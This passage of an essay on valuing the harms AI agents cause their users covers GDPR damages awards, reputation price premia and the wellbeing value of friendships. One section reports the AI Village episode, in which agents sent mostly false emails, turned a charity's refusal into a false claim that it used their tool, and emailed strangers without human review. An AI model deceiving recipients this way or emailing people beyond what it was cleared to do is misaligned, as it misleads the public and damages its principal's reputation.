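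The case most like the letter to the manager is *Quirin Privatbank* (2025). A bank employee mistakenly told someone outside the recruitment process about a job applicant's salary negotiations. According to heise online's *Job application data breach*, the applicant felt humiliated that this person, who worked in the same industry, knew the negotiations had failed, and he worried that employers would hear about it. Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, explain that such feelings can qualify for compensation if the claimant shows he has them. Judges cannot raise the award for serious fault by the organisation, because Article 82 exists to compensate, not to punish or deter. An award is therefore a better estimate of L, the value of the loss, than a sum that includes a punishment.

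Lawyers still argue over whether loss of control is itself damage or only a cause of damage. According to Allnutt and Becker, the Bundesgerichtshof acknowledged in November 2025 that the Court of Justice had used both "constitute" and "cause". It decided that loss of control is itself damage, because otherwise there would have to be some further harm between the loss of control and its tangible consequences, and it was unclear what that could be. The idea resembles the intrinsic preference for privacy that Lin measured, except that a claimant can receive money for lost control even if she doesn't much mind losing it.

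Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026) describes a German appeal court ruling from March 2026 that limits claims for loss of control over data. A customer had told a database company to stop sending him advertising, but an employee failed to record this and three more letters arrived. The court awarded him nothing. His name and business address were already public, and the judges said that people typically lose control of data when nobody can realistically stop it spreading further. On that reading, a letter seen by one discreet manager might not involve a loss of control, and the claimant would have to rely on her humiliation or worry, as the job applicant did.

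### What judges have awarded

The Court of Justice leaves the amounts in GDPR cases to national judges. The table also includes two claims against the European Commission, which the EU's General Court decided.

| Court | What happened | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Bonn Regional Court | Strangers linked a user's phone number to his Facebook profile, and the data appeared online | €250, later overturned |
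| EU General Court, 2025 | A Commission website sent a visitor's IP address to Meta in the United States | €400, appealed by both sides |
| Eight German appeal courts, 2025–26 | Meta recorded what users did on other companies' websites and apps | €500 to €3,000 |
| Duisburg Labour Court, 2024 | An email revealed information about one man's health | €10,000 |
| EU General Court, 2025 | The EU's anti-fraud office issued a press release about alleged fraud by a researcher | €50,000 |

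In the Bonn case, strangers had entered random phone numbers into a Facebook tool for finding friends and matched them to profiles. Data on about 533 million users appeared online in 2021. The claimant had made his number visible only to himself, but had kept a default setting that let everyone find him by it. He asked for at least €1,000. An appeal court in Cologne cancelled his €250 award, but in November 2024 the Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back for a new decision, because even a brief loss of control over data can be damage. It suggested that about €100 might be enough for loss of control alone, and that the cost of changing a phone number could serve as a guide. Replacement cost suits a phone number, but not data that can't be replaced, such as a medical history.

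Goodwin's *EU court orders damages for the unlawful transfer of personal data* describes the case of Thomas Bindl, who was awarded the €400. The judges applied a parallel regulation for EU institutions rather than the GDPR, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A Court of Justice notice, *Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl against the judgment* (2025), shows that he is asking for another €800. The Commission has also appealed. Tar (2025) reports in *Misapplied GDPR rules are focus of EU Commission's appeal to top court* that it disputes how the judges applied the requirement of non-material damage. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit against European Commission for alleged personal data transfers to third countries* lists the case as under appeal.

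The tracking awards come closest to a standard rate, because the conduct was much the same each time. Companies build Meta's "Business Tools" into their websites and apps, and the tools report visitors' activity to Meta. lifePR's *Meta-Überwachung* lists awards of €500 in Stuttgart, €1,200 in Naumburg, €1,500 in Dresden and Hamm, €2,000 in Brandenburg and €3,000 in Jena. The Oberlandesgericht München's *Ansprüche aufgrund der Nutzung von Drittanbieter-Tools durch Plattformbetreiber* (2025) gives €750 as an appropriate sum, and a later lifePR release, also called *Meta-Überwachung*, adds two awards of €1,500 in Schleswig in November 2026. The median across the eight courts is €1,500. That may be more than a typical claimant gets, since these are only cases that users won, and most of the figures come from a law firm that sues Meta.

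The Dresden awards are final, according to mobiFlip's *OLG Dresden verurteilt Meta zu Schadensersatz wegen Business Tools*, and so are Naumburg's, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Unerlaubte Datensammlung* (2026). The sums awarded in Jena and Schleswig may still change because the judges there allowed appeals to the Bundesgerichtshof, whose rulings could bring the amounts closer together.

The two largest awards in the table each concern one identifiable person. HÄRTING's *Health data disclosure leads to EUR 10,000 in damages* describes the Duisburg claimant as the technical manager of an air sports association and says that his employer revealed the information. The judgment of the Arbeitsgericht Duisburg shows that he sued the association's president and chose not to sue his employer. He had asked for at least €17,000. Agence Europe's *EU General Court orders European Commission to pay Greek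 scientist €50,000* (2025) reports the researcher's award. That amount is a poor guide to the value of privacy alone, because a public accusation of fraud also damages a reputation.

### A newsletter and a claim for €1,000

If people can claim money for small breaches, some will try to provoke such breaches. In March 2023 a man living in Austria, known in the judgment as TC, signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in the German town of Arnsberg. Thirteen days later he asked under the GDPR what data the company held about him. The company refused, calling the request abusive, and TC claimed at least €1,000 for the refusal. The company pointed to blog articles and lawyers' newsletters describing how he had done the same to other companies. CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR* calls people who do this "GDPR hoppers".

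Under a fixed tariff, claimants gain nothing by exaggerating a loss, but they can still profit by repeating the same claim against many companies. Suppose signing up with a company and sending it a request takes 15 minutes, and one company in ten pays €500 to avoid a lawsuit. Each request then earns the claimant €50 on average, or €200 an hour.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that refusing a legitimate request can give rise to compensation, but that a company may refuse even someone's first request if it is abusive. The company must prove two things:

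- The person met the formal conditions for a request, but the request did not serve the purpose of the right, which is to let people find out how an organisation uses their data and check that this is lawful.
- The person intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it.

Judges should consider whether the claimant had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon they made the request and how they behaved. Public reports of similar claims can count against the claimant, but only if other evidence supports the reports.

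Under a separate rule on causation, a person cannot recover for damage if his own conduct was its determining cause, even if the company broke the GDPR. The Court applied this rule to someone who hands over data to create a claim and then complains of losing control of it. A provider might try the same argument against a principal who approved an email without opening the attachment. But she was not trying to create a claim, and the provider would still have to show that her hurried approval, rather than the agent's choice of recipient, was the determining cause.

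Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the Arnsberg court then ruled against TC. The judge noted that he lived in Vienna, while the newsletter mostly advertised discounts at shops in western Germany and the company sold only within Germany. The judge also noted how soon he had made his request, and that he had given his full name when he didn't need to. His failure to complain to the data protection authority also counted against him, but this was weaker evidence because, as Taylor Wessing objects, the GDPR lets people go straight to court. The €1,000 claim took about three years and two courts to resolve, so many companies may find it cheaper to pay.

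### The American requirement of concrete harm

American claimants have a harder time winning damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had marked people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names matched names on a government list. A car dealer saw the warning and refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded each of them about $984 in damages under a statute and $6,353 to punish the company, about $60 million in all.

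In a class action against TransUnion, the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only people with a concrete injury could claim damages in federal court. The 1,853 class members whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses with misleading warnings met that test. The other 6,332 had the same kind of warning in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to any business during the period in question. The majority compared this to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer and held that these people could not claim damages for the warnings.

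The principal whose manager read her letter has a good argument for damages in both Europe and the United States, since someone she knows has learned something private. The two systems differ more when a letter reaches a stranger and nobody knows whether he opened it. In Europe she could recover for a well-founded fear that he will misuse it. In an American federal court, the risk of future harm would not be enough by itself for damages. Both rules settle only whether the loss counts, so neither helps to calculate L.

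### Using an award as a damage figure

If compensation follows a tariff based on court awards, a provider can budget for it and a user gains little by naming a high figure. In Aachen, a Meta user asked for €5,000 and received €1,500, according to lifePR's *Ausspähen im Internet*. The Dresden judges awarded €1,500 in each of four cases. Medienservice Sachsen, Saxony's press service, explains that users didn't have to show psychological harm or prove which websites had passed on their data. This also protects their privacy, because a woman who had looked up HIV clinics could receive compensation without telling the court about it.

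But she would receive no more than someone who had only looked up football scores. LifePR's *Meta Pixel und Business Tools* reports that the Jena judges justified their €3,000 by the long and extensive recording of a considerable part of the user's private life. That reason describes what Meta collected, and it could apply to millions of users. The largest award was six times the smallest, so a user's compensation may depend more on which judges hear her case than on how much the tracking hurt her.

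Judges may also award less to each person after a mass leak because the total would be so large, even though every claimant has a right to full compensation. The Facebook leak affected about six million people in Germany, according to The Express Tribune's *Facebook users in Germany can seek compensation for 2018–2019 data misuse* (2024). At €100 each, Meta would owe €600 million. More than 200,000 people have joined a class action over the tracking, as 5min.at's *Urteil gegen Meta* reports, and €1,500 each would come to at least €300 million.

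A company can expect to pay even less. Meta's lawyer said in 2024 that the company had won more than 6,000 cases over the Facebook leak, according to Verlagshaus Jaumann's *Leitentscheidungsverfahren*. HeadTopics' *Datenleck* quotes the consumer lawyer Christian Solmecke as saying that a leak alone is often worth only about €100, so lawyers rarely pursue single cases. If one victim in 20 claims and receives €1,500, the provider pays an average of €75 per victim. An agent that used €75 as L would protect its provider's budget instead of its principal.

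The amount for the letter to the manager depends on which award the judge takes as a model. The €100 for a leaked phone number is well below the $475 estimated earlier for the risk to her promotion and her time, and the €10,000 from Duisburg is far above it. The Duisburg case is closer in its facts because it concerned one person's health, but the association's president had written to all its members about the dispute, while the agent wrote to one manager.

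A court might not need to estimate the 5 per cent chance of a lost promotion. The claimant in the Facebook case also asked for a declaration that Meta must pay for any damage the leak causes later, and the Bundesgerichtshof overturned the rejection of that request. The principal could seek a modest sum now and claim the lost salary if she misses the promotion, though she might struggle to prove that the letter was the reason.

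## Unwanted emails sent in an organisation's name: measuring lost reputation

An agent can damage its user's reputation by behaving badly in the user's name, even if it reveals nothing private. Sage, the non-profit that runs AI Village, discovered this in late 2025. In AI Village, agents built on several companies' models each get a computer and an email account and work towards goals that Sage sets, while the public watches online.

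That autumn the agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and later a daily puzzle game. To promote them, those running on Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and game journalists. Sage's own account, AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that most of these emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody. One charity, Heifer International, replied and turned the tool down. An agent told the others that this refusal was "social proof", and they were soon claiming in emails that Heifer was using the tool around the world.

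In December Sage asked the agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could in a week, and they sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop." AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Sage's page about that week, has an AI-written summary with a warning that it may be inaccurate. The summary mentions one confirmed warm reply by Christmas Day, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

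Rob Pike, who helped create the Go language, received his email on Christmas Day. He publicly replied with a stream of obscenities and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed how the agent had found Pike's address in the records of a software project. Willison objected less to the agents' mistakes than to Sage letting them email strangers without a person checking the messages first.

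Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, replied that the agents had emailed few people until recently and that he expected the wasted time to be "pretty minimal". He accepted that Sage should probably have acted during the earlier campaign. Sage has now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

Several parties lost something:

- The recipients lost time. If 300 people each spent two minutes on an email, at $25 an hour, the total is $250.
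- Sage lost standing with some of the recipients, and with people who read about the affair in articles such as Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*.
- Heifer International had its name attached to a tool it had declined.
- Anthropic took some of the blame. Willison saw comments from people outraged that the company would send such emails, though it had no part in the project.

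Binksmith was probably right about the time. Sage's lost reputation is harder to measure, because Sage has few sales to lose and AI Village's review of 2025 gives no figure for lost donations. Economists have mostly measured reputation among sellers, whose customers pay extra for a good one.

### What a good name adds to a price

The price-premium method compares what buyers pay a trusted seller and an unknown one for the same goods. The difference is used to estimate how much buyers value reputation, based on what they actually paid. But trusted sellers also tend to write clearer listings and answer questions faster, so a simple comparison counts the effects of their skill as effects of their reputation.

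In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had one person sell as both an established seller and a newcomer. John Swanson, a co-author, dealt in old postcards on the auction site eBay, where more than 2,000 buyers had rated him positively and only one negatively. He made up 200 pairs of similar lots, such as two batches of Valentine cards, and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his own identity and the other to one of seven identities with no history. He offered the same service under every identity, and put the two lots in a pair on sale two weeks apart so that nobody would notice the match.

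Swanson accidentally gave two pairs different starting prices, which left 198 pairs to compare. His established identity did better in 81, the new identities did better in 58, and the other 59 showed no difference, usually because neither lot sold. The established identity sold 63 per cent of its lots, against 56 per cent for the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more.

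That estimate is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 19 per cent, and a different treatment of lots that sold at exactly the minimum bid raises the estimate to about 19 per cent. Some of the premium may also have come from past customers who knew Swanson's service first-hand. People who had rated him before the experiment accounted for 24 per cent of the bidding on lots listed under his established identity and 11 per cent on the others.

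### From a premium to a sum of money

Suppose an agent ruins a seller's reputation so completely that buyers treat her as a newcomer. She loses the premium each year until she has rebuilt her name. Let π be the premium, S her yearly sales, T the number of years she needs to rebuild, and r the discount rate, which makes money in later years count for less. Then the value of her reputation is

V = πS ÷ (1 + r) + πS ÷ (1 + r)² + … + πS ÷ (1 + r)^T

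With yearly sales of $50,000 and a premium of 8.1 per cent, πS is $4,050. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the sum depends on T as follows:

| Years to rebuild | Value of the reputation |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3,857 |
| 2 | $7,531 |
| 5 | $17,534 |

These figures are slightly too high if the $50,000 already includes the premium, because the 8.1 per cent is a share of a newcomer's lower price. The yearly loss is then about $3,750. But the figures leave out the extra lots that fail to sell. A fall from 63 sales to 56 is one-ninth, or about $5,600 a year for this seller, although she keeps the unsold postcards and can list them again.

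The rebuilding time is the least reliable number in the formula. Swanson's lots typically sold for about $15, so $50,000 a year is roughly 3,300 sales. If half the buyers leave a rating, as Resnick and Zeckhauser found was normal on eBay, she needs well over a year to collect 2,000 ratings again.

But she may not need 2,000. *Learning from Online Ratings*, a more recent analysis of eBay data, estimates that 25 transactions are enough to tell a good seller from a bad one with more than 95 per cent accuracy. This seller would complete 25 sales in three days, and the premium on them is about $30. Buyers may take longer to be convinced, though. Swanson's new identities had earned up to 17 positive ratings each by the end of the main experiment, and the gap between them and his established identity had not detectably narrowed.

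### Why one bad message costs less than a reputation

The 8.1 per cent is the difference between having a reputation and having none. An agent that sends one rude email to a customer rarely destroys its principal's whole reputation. If every such email cost her $7,531, ten of them would cost $75,310, ten times what her whole reputation was worth. The loss from one email is the value of her reputation before it minus the value after it.

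Resnick and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of a smaller difference in reputation. They bought lots from three of the new identities and left each seller one or two negative ratings, complaining that the postcards were not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair from a seller with a negative rating and the other from a similar seller without one. The sellers with negative ratings sold 14 lots and the others sold 16. The negative ratings had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay.

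With only 35 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The complaints were also brief and came from accounts with no history, so buyers may not have believed them. Resnick and colleagues thought it most likely that buyers never saw the complaints, because eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click to see more. In the American Marketing Association interview *When a trust badge changes what sellers do* (2026), a researcher reports that fewer than 1 per cent of buyers on another marketplace looked at the detailed seller ratings.

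Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. Before a seller's first negative rating, sales grew by 5 per cent a week, and afterwards they shrank by 8 per cent a week. Later negative ratings mattered much less. The study was observational, so a seller who had started to neglect customers might have lost sales anyway. But if the pattern is right, an agent's first public mistake harms its principal's reputation far more than its fifth, and an average over all five would understate the harm from the first.

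An eBay seller can also limit her loss by starting again under a new name, so she never has to lose more than the value of her old reputation. Sage can't easily do this because its funders know who runs it, and a person using her own name can't do it at all.

### What newer studies add about ratings and pay

Employers may pay well-reviewed workers more partly because those workers have more experience. *Bidding for Reputation* (Cui, 2025) uses 2.7 million bids for programming jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where workers compete for short contracts, to estimate that employers would pay 22 to 24 percentage points more for a worker with five good reviews than for the same kind of worker with none. About half of this premium arose because good reviews made employers expect better work, and the rest because workers become more productive with each job. An agent that ruins a freelancer's reviews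 leaves her skills intact, so only the half that comes from employers' expectations is at risk.

Cui also found that even bad reviews slightly raised a worker's chance of being hired, presumably because they showed some experience. For a typical worker, 65 per cent of the value of the first review went to the employers who might hire her later. So a damage figure based on the seller's premium leaves out what buyers lose when they can no longer tell which sellers are good.

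Luca's study of the restaurant-review site Yelp, described in Mother Jones' *Good Reviews are Good for Business*, found that an extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. A tenth of a star had no fixed value, because Yelp rounded ratings to the nearest half star. Revenue stayed fairly flat until a restaurant's average crossed a rounding point, then jumped.

Yelp rounds average ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant with 100 reviews averaging 3.26 shows 3.5 stars. One more one-star review would lower the average to 3.24 and the displayed rating to 3. If the restaurant has yearly revenue of $500,000, and half a star is worth half as much as a whole one, that review would cost it between $12,500 and $22,500 a year. If its average were 3.40 instead, the same review would lower it to 3.38, and the restaurant would still show 3.5 stars and lose almost nothing.

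An agent that doesn't know its user's exact average rating can still estimate the expected loss. One bad review among 100 lowers the average by about 0.022 stars, which gives it roughly a 4.5 per cent chance of crossing a rounding point. The expected loss is about $560 to $1,000. That figure is reasonable for guiding the agent's decisions, but it is a poor basis for compensation because it is wrong for almost every restaurant.

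Restaurants that don't cross a rounding threshold may have costs too. *Chasing Stars* (Hunter, 2020) showed that rounding gives firms a reason to spend money on staying just above the threshold. In Luca's study, chains gained nothing measurable from better ratings, perhaps because diners already knew what to expect from them.

A lower rating can reduce a worker's income more steeply. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, which Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* summarises, Jun and colleagues studied a home-repair platform where customers gave non-white workers an average of 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. The non-white workers earned 9 per cent less. At Yelp's rate, a gap of 0.07 stars would be worth less than 1 per cent. Small differences can have this effect when a platform uses ratings to put workers in pay brackets. The pay gap disappeared for new workers once the platform replaced stars with a thumbs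 up or down, which suggests that the ratings had caused it. Rice University's *Hidden costs of gig work* reports that some platforms also remove workers whose rating falls too low. One more complaint can then cost a worker all her income from that platform.

Unwanted emails, like star ratings, have a threshold at which the loss jumps. Most people who receive an unwanted thank-you note delete it, and the sender loses very little. The sender loses much more when someone with a large audience publishes the note, as Pike did. Suppose one email in 300 leads to publicity that costs the sender $9,000. The expected loss is then $30 an email, so an agent following the steering rule should send a thank-you note only if it is worth more than $30 to its principal.

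### How courts price a reputation without sales

The $9,000 is invented, and the price-premium method can't produce a real figure for a principal who sells nothing. Courts have the same difficulty in defamation cases, where a person sues over a false statement that damaged her reputation. In England, she can receive general damages for harm that doesn't appear in any accounts. This sum covers the injury to her reputation and her distress, and is also meant to show the public that the statement was false. Judges consider how serious the allegation was, how many people read it and whether the publisher apologised.

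Courts set damages for lost reputation largely by comparison. In *John v MGN* (1995), a jury awarded the singer Elton John £75,000 in compensation for a newspaper's false story about his eating habits. The Court of Appeal cut this to £25,000. It also allowed lawyers and judges to tell future juries about libel awards approved on appeal and the usual sums for physical injuries, so that jurors could compare the harm done by an article with, for example, the loss of an eye.

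Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, explain why jurors need such comparisons. They described injury cases to people eligible for jury service in Texas. Some participants rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely the company should be punished, and some chose an amount of punitive damages, which a company pays as punishment on top of compensation. Participants largely agreed in their ratings, but the amounts they chose varied enormously.

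Everyone knows roughly what a 5 out of 6 means because the rating scale has a top and a bottom. Dollar awards have no upper limit, and nobody had told the participants what a moderately bad case was worth. Two jurors might agree that case B is twice as bad as case A and case C four times as bad as case A, and set their awards in proportion. If one starts at $10,000 for case A and the other at $500,000, every award by the second juror will be 50 times as large, even though they agree on how the cases compare.

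When the same three researchers ran more than 500 mock juries, deliberation raised the sums and made them even less predictable. These experiments dealt with punishment rather than lost reputation, but a juror compensating someone for a damaged reputation also has to choose a number from a scale with no upper limit.

An agent's provider could borrow the courts' solution by putting agreed sums on a few reference cases, like the standard oil spills that Arrow and colleagues proposed. It shouldn't copy the amounts from libel awards, because part of each award pays for publicly correcting a false statement. Pike's complaint that a machine had emailed him was true, so Sage would have no claim against him, however much his post damaged its reputation. Heifer International would also find it hard to sue Sage, because a false claim that a charity uses a free tool hardly makes people think less of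 the charity.

### Whether people blame the agent or its principal

An AI agent's bad email harms its user's reputation only if people hold the user responsible for it. Carro and Lagnado tested how people assign blame in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), using a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100. When the user had set only the goal, the AI averaged 78 and the user 45. In a later experiment, where the user had also told the AI to do the hacking, the user averaged 87 and the AI 47.

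Sage set only a goal, and its agents chose to pursue it by email. People should therefore blame the agents more, if the result from the bank robbery scenario also applies to thank-you notes. But participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales, so they could blame the AI without blaming the user less. They gave the user a blame score of 45, which is high for someone who had only asked for money.

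Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, gave 199 mock jurors stories about accidental harm, including a leaked manuscript and lost business data, and asked them to divide 100 per cent of the fault. Only 36 per cent assigned any fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again among the victim, the company that deployed the AI and the person who used it. In 48 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the user's share rose noticeably while the company took on less than the AI's full share. Some of the increase was rescaling, because the remaining shares have to grow when one party drops out. After allowing for that, the user's share still rose in 16 of 95 answers.

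Courts can hold a company responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. RNZ (2026) recalls the case of a traveller who received wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and the traveller received compensation.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) studied messages between people, though not unwanted emails. Participants read a message from an imaginary friend, with or without a label saying that AI had helped to write it. The label made thanks and apologies weaker evidence that the friend was warm, and boasting and blaming weaker evidence that he was cold. On this account, an AI-written thank-you note earns its sender less goodwill than a personal one, which lowers the benefit in the steering rule, but it shouldn't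 make him look worse than sending nothing.

Pike's fury doesn't fit that pattern. The imaginary friend had at least decided to say thank you, whereas nobody at Sage had decided to thank Pike. He also addressed his complaint to "you people" and objected to the money and equipment that go into AI, so Sage wasn't his main target. The name at the bottom of a message affects whose reputation it damages. Pike's email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5" as well as "AI Village", which helps to explain why some readers blamed Anthropic.

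Some agents send emails without naming the user they are acting for. Fast Company describes how an academic named Shevlin received a thoughtful email about his work from an agent, and the Stanford student who had built it didn't come forward for most of a month. Anonymity leaves the user's reputation at little risk, but the recipient still spends just as long reading the email. A damage figure should therefore include recipients' time as well as the user's lost reputation. Otherwise, an agent could lower the figure by leaving the user's name off the email.

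## A damaged friendship or family tie: valuing relationships through life satisfaction

The agent that answered news of a father's death with a link for booking a meeting put a friendship at risk. Friends don't pay extra for a good reputation, as customers do, and few people would accept money to lose a friend. Economists have instead compared people's life satisfaction when they see their friends more or less often, and calculated what change in income goes with the same difference in satisfaction.

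Powdthavee (2008), in *Putting a price tag on friends, relatives, and neighbours*, valued social contact using the British Household Panel Survey. Its interviewers questioned the same 10,000 or more adults every autumn. People rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and said how often they met friends and relatives and talked to neighbours. Powdthavee estimated that more social contact was worth up to £85,000 a year.

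First Things' *The Price of Happiness* (2007) quotes a news story that gives more of these values. Regular chats with neighbours were worth £40,000 a year, marriage £54,000 and living together £82,500. Being widowed reduced satisfaction by as much as losing £200,000 a year, which is far more than most people earn.

### From a questionnaire to a sum of money

The usual calculation starts with a regression, a statistical method that finds the numbers a and b that best fit thousands of people's answers:

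life satisfaction = a × ln(income) + b × social contact + other factors

The other factors include age, health and whether someone has a job. The logarithm has the same purpose as in the photograph example.

Suppose someone with income y loses an amount of contact, ℓ. Her satisfaction falls by b × ℓ. To find the extra income X that would bring it back to where it was, set the gain from money equal to the loss:

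a × ln((y + X) ÷ y) = b × ℓ

X = y × (e^(bℓ/a) − 1)

Her income therefore has to rise by a factor of e^(bℓ/a). This is the earlier formula for willingness to accept, with v = bℓ/a. Unlike the invented v in the photograph example, this one comes from data, and nobody has to name a price.

Fujiwara (2013), in *A General Method for Valuing Non-Market Goods Using Wellbeing Data*, would still not call X a willingness to accept. People want things besides satisfaction, so the amount they would accept can differ from the amount that would keep them equally satisfied. For example, the Facebook users felt better after a month away but still wanted $86 to stay away for another month.

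The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) lists published estimates of *a*, all converted to a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. The table applies some of them to the same loss, a fall of 0.2 points for one year, for someone with an income of £30,673, average UK earnings in 2019.

| Source of the estimate | a | Extra income needed |
|---|---|---|
| British adults followed from age 34 to 42 | 0.13 | £112,200 |
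| Swedish lottery winners, long-run effect (low estimate) | 0.35 | £23,600 |
| Swedish lottery winners, long-run effect (high estimate) | 0.50 | £15,100 |
| British lottery winners, short-run effect | 1.7 | £3,800 |
| British survey of hypothetical choices | 1.96 | £3,300 |

The largest sum is 34 times the smallest, although the person loses the same amount of satisfaction in every row. With a at 0.13, a fall of 0.2 points gives a sum even larger than Powdthavee's £85,000. Small values of a also exaggerate differences between losses. If the fall is 0.4 points instead of 0.2, the smallest sum roughly doubles to £6,900, but the largest rises to about £635,000.

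### Why money seems to buy so little satisfaction

Powdthavee also found that actual changes in income had very little effect on happiness. His large figures may therefore reflect the weak effect of money measured in the survey as much as a strong effect of friends.

One reason is that the regression holds the other factors constant. If a pay rise lets someone move to a drier flat and her health improves, the regression attributes the extra satisfaction to her health and none of it to income. Fujiwara argues that this makes *a* too small and the resulting valuations too high. But satisfied people also tend to earn more later, and this reverse causation makes *a* look too large.

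Lottery wins help isolate the effect of money because luck decides who gets it. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) used them to study wealth in Sweden in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. Fujiwara used British lottery wins as an instrument for household income, relying only on the differences in income that came from winning. He estimated the effects of income and unemployment on satisfaction separately, then combined them to put the cost of unemployment at about £10,700 a year. An earlier study by Clark and Oswald had put it at £23,000 a month on top of lost wages, roughly 26 times as much.

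Using lottery wins doesn't settle what a should be, though. The Swedish estimates are less than a third of the British one. The Swedish study looked at wins above $100,000 and measured satisfaction years later, when people may have got used to being rich. The British study looked at the immediate effect of small wins, but its data is now more than 20 years old. The Swedish estimates imply higher compensation for a damaged friendship, so a user could cite them to ask for more while a provider cited the British one to pay less.

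The estimate of b is also uncertain, because friends aren't assigned at random the way lottery winnings are. Seeing friends may make people happier, but happier people may also go out more. Following the same people over time removes the effect of fixed differences in temperament, but not the effect of something temporary, such as a spell of depression that both lowers someone's satisfaction and keeps her at home.

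The survey question also asked about friends and relatives in general. If an agent offends one of a user's ten friends and the friendship ends, she may see the other nine more often, so her total contact may hardly change despite the loss. Someone might also value her only brother, whom she sees twice a year, far more than the colleagues she has lunch with every day.

### What the Treasury pays for a point of satisfaction

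UK officials use a standard price for life satisfaction, so they don't have to choose a value of *a* each time. *The Green Book 2026* defines a wellbeing year, or WELLBY, as a change of one point on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives a recommended value of £13,000 per WELLBY, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update its wellbeing guidance, the Chancellor pointed to the 2021 version and announced no new one, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

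The UK government paper shows how its economists reached the two ends of the range:

- The lower figure starts from the £70,158 that the government assigns to a year in full health. The economists assumed that a healthy person scores 8 for satisfaction and that someone indifferent between living and dying scores 1. Dividing £70,158 by the difference of seven points gives £10,023.
- The higher figure divides average earnings of £30,673 by the largest estimate of a, 1.96. That gives about £15,600, which they rounded up to £16,000.

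Wellbeing valuation doesn't ask anyone to price a friendship, but both figures behind the Treasury's version come from asking people what they would pay for something else. The value of a healthy year comes from surveys about risks to life, and the 1.96 comes from 282 people making hypothetical choices.

The economists also wanted a result that agreed with values the government already used. They objected that setting a at 0.35 would make one point of satisfaction worth about £80,000 a year, more than the value of a whole year of life. The £13,000 therefore partly reflects a decision to keep official figures consistent. That is sensible for a government that has to compare hospitals with parks, but the figure may be too low for someone who values her friends more than money.

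Suppose the friend who received the booking link stays away for a year, and this lowers the user's life satisfaction by 0.1 points. At £13,000 a point, the user's loss is £1,300. If the chance of such a rift was 1 in 20, the expected loss from sending the message was £65, while the agent saved the user perhaps two minutes by not asking her to write the reply. The friend is also harmed by the rift, and if her loss is the same size, the expected loss for the two of them is £130.

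Valuing a permanent rift requires an assumption about how people adapt. If the loss is 0.1 points in the first year and halves every year after that, it adds up to 0.2 points, or £2,600. If the loss never fades, it adds up to £26,000 over twenty years.

### Bereavement and the law

Courts rarely have to value a friendship that has cooled, but they often have to deal with family ties ended by death. In *A New Approach to Awarding Compensation in Courts*, Powdthavee and Oswald (2007) acknowledged that asking what sum would make up for a daughter's death would be "morally offensive to many". They proposed using life satisfaction instead, and estimated that it would take £114,000 a year to offset the loss of a partner, £89,000 for a child and £16,000 for a sibling.

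The ranking is plausible, but the amounts are unstable. Scientific American's *Putting a Price Tag on Death* reports different figures from the same two researchers, with a sibling's death valued at only $2,000 a year and a friend's at $16,000. The £16,000 figure for a sibling was worth about $32,000 at the exchange rate of the time, 16 times as much. In *Death, happiness, and the calculation of compensatory damages*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) also considered whether bereavement changes how much satisfaction people get from money. If grief leaves someone unable to enjoy what she buys, even a very large sum may not restore her satisfaction.

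In England and Wales, the *Fatal Accidents Act 1976* sets a single bereavement award for everyone, £15,120, paid once. *The Damages for Bereavement (Variation of Sum) (England and Wales) Order 2020* raised it from £12,980. The award is less than two months' worth of Powdthavee and Oswald's figure for a partner, but the two sums have different purposes. Parallel Parliament's *Accidents* (2026) quotes the justice minister Sarah Sackman as saying that the award acknowledges grief and is not meant to reflect the value of the life lost. Relatives who depended on the dead person's income can claim separately for its loss, and Clyde & Co's *Fatal Accidents Act dependency claims* (2026) explains that those damages are in proportion to the injury the relatives have suffered.

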